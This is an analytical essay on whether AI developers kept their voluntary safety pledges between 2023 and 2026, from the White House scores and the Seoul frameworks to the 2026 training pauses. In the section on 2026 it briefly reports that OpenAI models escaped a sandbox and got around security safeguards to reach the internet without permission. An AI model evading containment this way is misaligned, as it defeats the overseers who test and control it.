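Yet Anthropic signed the Accord four days after losing in the appeals court. The arithmetic helps explain why. If a developer sees a one-in-ten chance each quarter that the government will turn on it, its effective discount factor falls from 0.83 to about 0.75, and the later loss from a breach falls from 9.8 to 5.9, still well above the 2 it would gain by breaking its word. An unreliable government can therefore get developers to keep promises that they would gain little by breaking. But the developer in the third row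 of the first table would gain 3.6 by skipping its safety work and would now lose only about 3.5 later, so it would no longer do the work.

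## What developers have done with their pledges since 2023

Between 2023 and December 2026, AI developers made enough pledges to allow a rough test of the theory. Under the basic condition, a developer keeps its word when it would gain less from a breach than it would later lose. A breach gains little if the promise requires little sacrifice, and the loss comes sooner if others can see the breach. Developers should therefore keep promises that require little sacrifice and are easy to check, and break those that are demanding and hard to check. Companies that deal with each other often should also comply more, because they have more to lose if cooperation ends.

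A company may also keep an easy promise because it would have done the same thing anyway. A record of kept promises can therefore fit the theory even if no pledge changed what a company did.

### The White House scores

The best-studied pledges are the eight commitments that companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues used their 30 indicators to score all 16 companies. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

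The averages for the eight commitments differ widely. The last column below is a rough judgement of how each promise fits the theory and does not come from the study:

| Commitment | Average score | Cost and visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Cheap, since a shared standard exists; easy to check |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Mostly cheap; easy to check |
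| Research risks to society | 55% | Too vague to cost much |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Joining a forum is cheap; what members share is hidden |
| Test models for dangers | 35% | Costly if thorough; partly hidden |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Cheap on a small scale; easy to check |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Fairly cheap; easy to check |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Costly; hidden |

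The top and bottom rows fit the prediction. In the top row, half of the companies got most of the points automatically because they make no audio or images, but the eight that do still averaged 84 per cent. In the study's text, Palantir is one of 11 companies that scored nothing on protecting model weights, which makes the average 17 per cent. The study's table gives Palantir full marks, which would make the average 23 per cent.

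Rewards for reporting flaws are an exception. They are fairly cheap, and companies that offer them want people to know, yet eight companies got no points on this measure. Perhaps inviting strangers to expose mistakes has drawbacks for a company beyond the prize money.

A larger problem is that the scores count published evidence, so a company that keeps a promise without publishing evidence will score badly. A zero for weight security means that the researchers found no public proof of it. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did, so saying nothing about the other seven does not breach them.

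Public reporting is therefore the cleanest test. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations. Visibility can't explain the difference, because anyone can check whether a company has published either kind of report. The companies that published no evaluations may have run none, or may have disliked the results. Some may not have owed a report, because the commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available or, in the September version, than the company's own best. Even so, the difference is fairly good evidence that companies keep the part of a visible promise that suits them.

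### What the link with the Frontier Model Forum can show

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, who averaged 74 per cent. The other ten averaged 41 per cent. The theory predicts such a gap, because Forum members meet regularly, share information and have a joint reputation to protect.

But these six were also among the richest and most closely watched companies on the list, and they had staff to spare for writing safety reports. The commitments also suited them better. Wang and colleagues point out that securing model weights makes little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models. Membership also earned points directly, because one indicator is whether a company belongs to a body that shares information on risks. Leaving out that indicator narrows the gap only slightly, from about 34 percentage points to 32.

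Early signatories also scored higher, but six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were or became Forum members, so this is nearly the same finding. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, but it had lost most of its staff by the time the researchers scored it, so it makes a poor comparison. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum only in May 2024. Scores from before and after that date might show whether membership changed their conduct, but the study has only one score per company.

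The study has no scores from before July 2023 either, so it cannot show whether the commitments themselves changed anything. Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves, and excluded leaks and press reports. The study therefore could not register the best-known reported breach of a promise that was expensive to keep and hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI got the study's top score for a period in which, according to *Fortune*'s sources, it never gave its alignment team the computing power it had promised.

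### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This promise was easy to keep and to check, since it required only one document by a set date.

By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework as of March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before they signed, so the promise did not require them to do anything new. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in roughly the last week before the summit, which suggests that the deadline at least affected their timing. All six Forum members met the deadline, compared with six of the other 14 companies, though it is again unclear whether membership was the reason. France's own leading developer,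 Mistral, had not published a framework.

One of the 12 documents was only a draft, which Elon Musk's company xAI published as the summit opened. It applied only to models not yet in development. xAI promised a revised version within three months but took six. In July 2025, while the revision was overdue, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI. That month the US Defense Department awarded xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The delay therefore caused xAI some embarrassment but no obvious loss of business. The companies that had published nothing do not seem to have suffered either.

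The Seoul text also contained a much more demanding promise. Companies were to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Nearly all the companies had failed to put a number on the risk they would tolerate or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Publishing a framework was easy, but without these details no one could tell whether a company had broken the harder promise.

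### The slowdown of 2026

In 2023 and 2024, companies mostly pledged to test and report. In 2026 some developers began to talk about slowing down, a much larger commitment. At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor joined it. In June Anthropic said it would support a pause if well-resourced laboratories in several countries would "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company named arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few specifics.

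The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. It required nothing of the signatories' employers, but Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. A public list of rivals who also want to slow down can reduce the kind of doubt that kept players in the laboratory games from cooperating, though it does not remove the temptation to race.

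In August, OpenAI became the first developer to stop any of its work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it had paused some frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI tests models. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks, and lasted two weeks for the newest models meant for release. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, adds that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after that. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI also accepted a lasting increase in its computing needs, since its new monitoring took about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

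*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing, because it can use the freed chips to serve customers.

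Amodei's first essay appeared the next morning. Amodei committed Anthropic to only one of its three steps, embedded evaluators. The other two, common limits among companies in democracies and talks with authoritarian governments, depended on others. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed early in the afternoon and Hassabis in the evening, adding that the details needed work. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the direction but promised nothing they could later break.

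OpenAI paused again eight days later. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. Midway through the pause, OpenAI signed the White House Accord, which does not limit speed.

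Developers kept releasing new models in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model with a perfect score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, though with a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini model to self-improvement, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. These releases do not prove that the September endorsements of a slower pace were insincere, because developers may have trained much of what they released before anyone made those endorsements.

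On 30 November Amodei announced the largest unilateral steps so far. Constantin lists them:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, of its next generation of models from November to January. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then.
- It paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better ways to detect misuse.
- It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of capabilities research.
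- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving later ones.

According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the six-week delay. In the same passage, Amodei described American developers as rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China.

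The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to require. The essay proposes perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A developer that trained four models a year covered by the rule would wait a total of 8 weeks a year under Anthropic's version and 34 to 51 weeks under the legal one. The difference is understandable, because a company that waited 90 days alone would give its rivals a large head start. It also means that how Anthropic behaves under the voluntary version is weak evidence of how it would behave under the full rule.

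OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want laboratories to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each step up in capability. Lotz reports proposals for shared standards but no matching delay.

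### Words, acts and obligations

The steps of 2026 differ in what they cost and in what anyone else had to do in return:

| Step | Kind | Could rivals check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statements at Davos; endorsements of 12 September | Words | Nothing to check |
| Employees' statement | Request to the government | Nothing to check |
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | Unilateral act | Only through OpenAI's own account |
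| Embedded evaluators | Unilateral promise by Anthropic, then by OpenAI | Yes, since evaluators can report what access they got |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Unilateral act | Possibly through METR staff inside Anthropic |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Unilateral act | Yes |
| White House Accord | Parallel promises to the government | In part, but it does not cover speed |

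No public agreement obliges one developer to slow down if another does. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January while OpenAI races, neither has broken a promise to the other. In the running example, this means the developers have not yet made the pledge, though they have discussed it at length and some have restrained themselves.

### Did anyone slow down because a rival did?

Showing that one developer slowed because of another requires measuring the slowdown, establishing that it followed the rival's, and ruling out the developer's own reasons for slowing. No public case meets all three requirements. OpenAI's August pause came before any rival's. Its September pause came eight days after Amodei's essay, but the escape of OpenAI's own model is enough to explain it. Anthropic's delay came after two pauses by OpenAI, but Amodei attributed it to a higher standard for alignment and security.

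Outsiders would also struggle to measure slowdowns this short. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, a six-week delay shortens the horizon of a developer's next model by about a fifth. METR's margin of error for a single model is usually wider than that. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November. METR's embedded staff could settle this if they saw the earlier schedule and were allowed to publish what they saw.

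The promise about evaluators comes closest to a matched step. OpenAI made a similar promise within hours of Anthropic's and followed Anthropic in practice within about two months, though with narrower access. The promise was easy to match because it was visible and did not require OpenAI to slow any development.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes such matching to recruitment. New employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice are asked to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then "almost without fail" become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they fit in. The mechanism works without threats or formal agreements, but it should favour practices that recruits can see and admire.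 A rival that copied Anthropic's evaluators to appeal to recruits might have no similar reason to copy its training delay.

Reciprocal restraint between rivals can be much easier to recognize. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. By early August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. Kennedy had stated the condition openly, other countries could detect a test from abroad, and the signatories took on the same obligation. Anthropic stated no such condition for any of its steps of 30 November, so a rival does not know what Anthropic would do in return if the rival slowed down too.

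### Protecting a lead or buying goodwill

Critics see self-interest in these pledges. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was boasting to investors of a $30 trillion potential market and had managed two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf's criticism is that Amodei was very worried, but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Karpf also objects to comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, since banks listen to supervisors because the government can penalize them. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, it would prove they were after "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

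Some safety advocates are just as doubtful. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* argues that the companies' statements about pausing are deliberately vague and that readers should judge the companies by their actions. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front to set an example. He argues that this also pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and that the example Anthropic sets is still inadequate.

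Goodwill has value for these companies. In Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman says he accepts the cost to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after it announced the delay, a gain of roughly $100 billion based on the company's value when trading began. Investors may have thought that better security was worth a six-week delay, or taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic had a comfortable lead. Rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had also circulated over the weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

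Self-interest does not make a pledge worthless, since a relational contract depends on it. But a developer's motive affects when it will stop keeping its word:

| What happens | Conditional cooperator | Developer protecting its lead | Developer buying goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival verifiably slows down | Slows further or keeps its pace down | Uses the chance to pull ahead | Does whatever looks best |
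| The developer falls behind | Keeps pacing if rivals do | Loses interest in pacing | Keeps pacing while the public cares |
| Nobody outside can see | Keeps its promise | Keeps it only if it costs nothing | Breaks it if it costs much |
| It proposes rules | Accepts those that cost it most | Prefers those that hold back followers | Prefers those that sound strict |

The record is most relevant to the last row. In June the programmer Jeremy Howard proposed a test, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research and should give everyone else access to it. The frontier would then stop moving, and the leader would lose some of its power over the rest. Anthropic's wait adopts the first half of this idea for 14 days. Its pause on general releases goes against the second half, although Anthropic has a safety reason for it. A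 legal waiting period would also fall most heavily on whichever company reached a new level first, which in late 2026 could well have been Anthropic, so it is hard to explain as a rule designed to hold back followers. But the leader also has the most to gain from rules that followers find expensive, such as compulsory audits, and Amodei proposes those too.

By Karpf's test, OpenAI looks more sincere than Anthropic, because it did postpone its share offering. But it also had weaker financial results to show investors. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 per cent to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter exceeded $11.5 billion. Some commenters quoted by Liu raised a similar doubt about OpenAI's August pause, wondering whether safety would become the standard excuse for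 a training run that had gone badly.

The other rows of the table have hardly been tested. Anthropic has not yet had to choose between pacing and catching up, and no rival has offered it a verified slowdown. Its decision in January will show whether it is cooperating sincerely or protecting a lead only if something else changes first. If Anthropic extended the delay after OpenAI or Google had opened its training schedule to inspectors and held back too, that would be the first good evidence of conditional cooperation. If it restarted on time after rivals had raced through December, that would be consistent with either motive.
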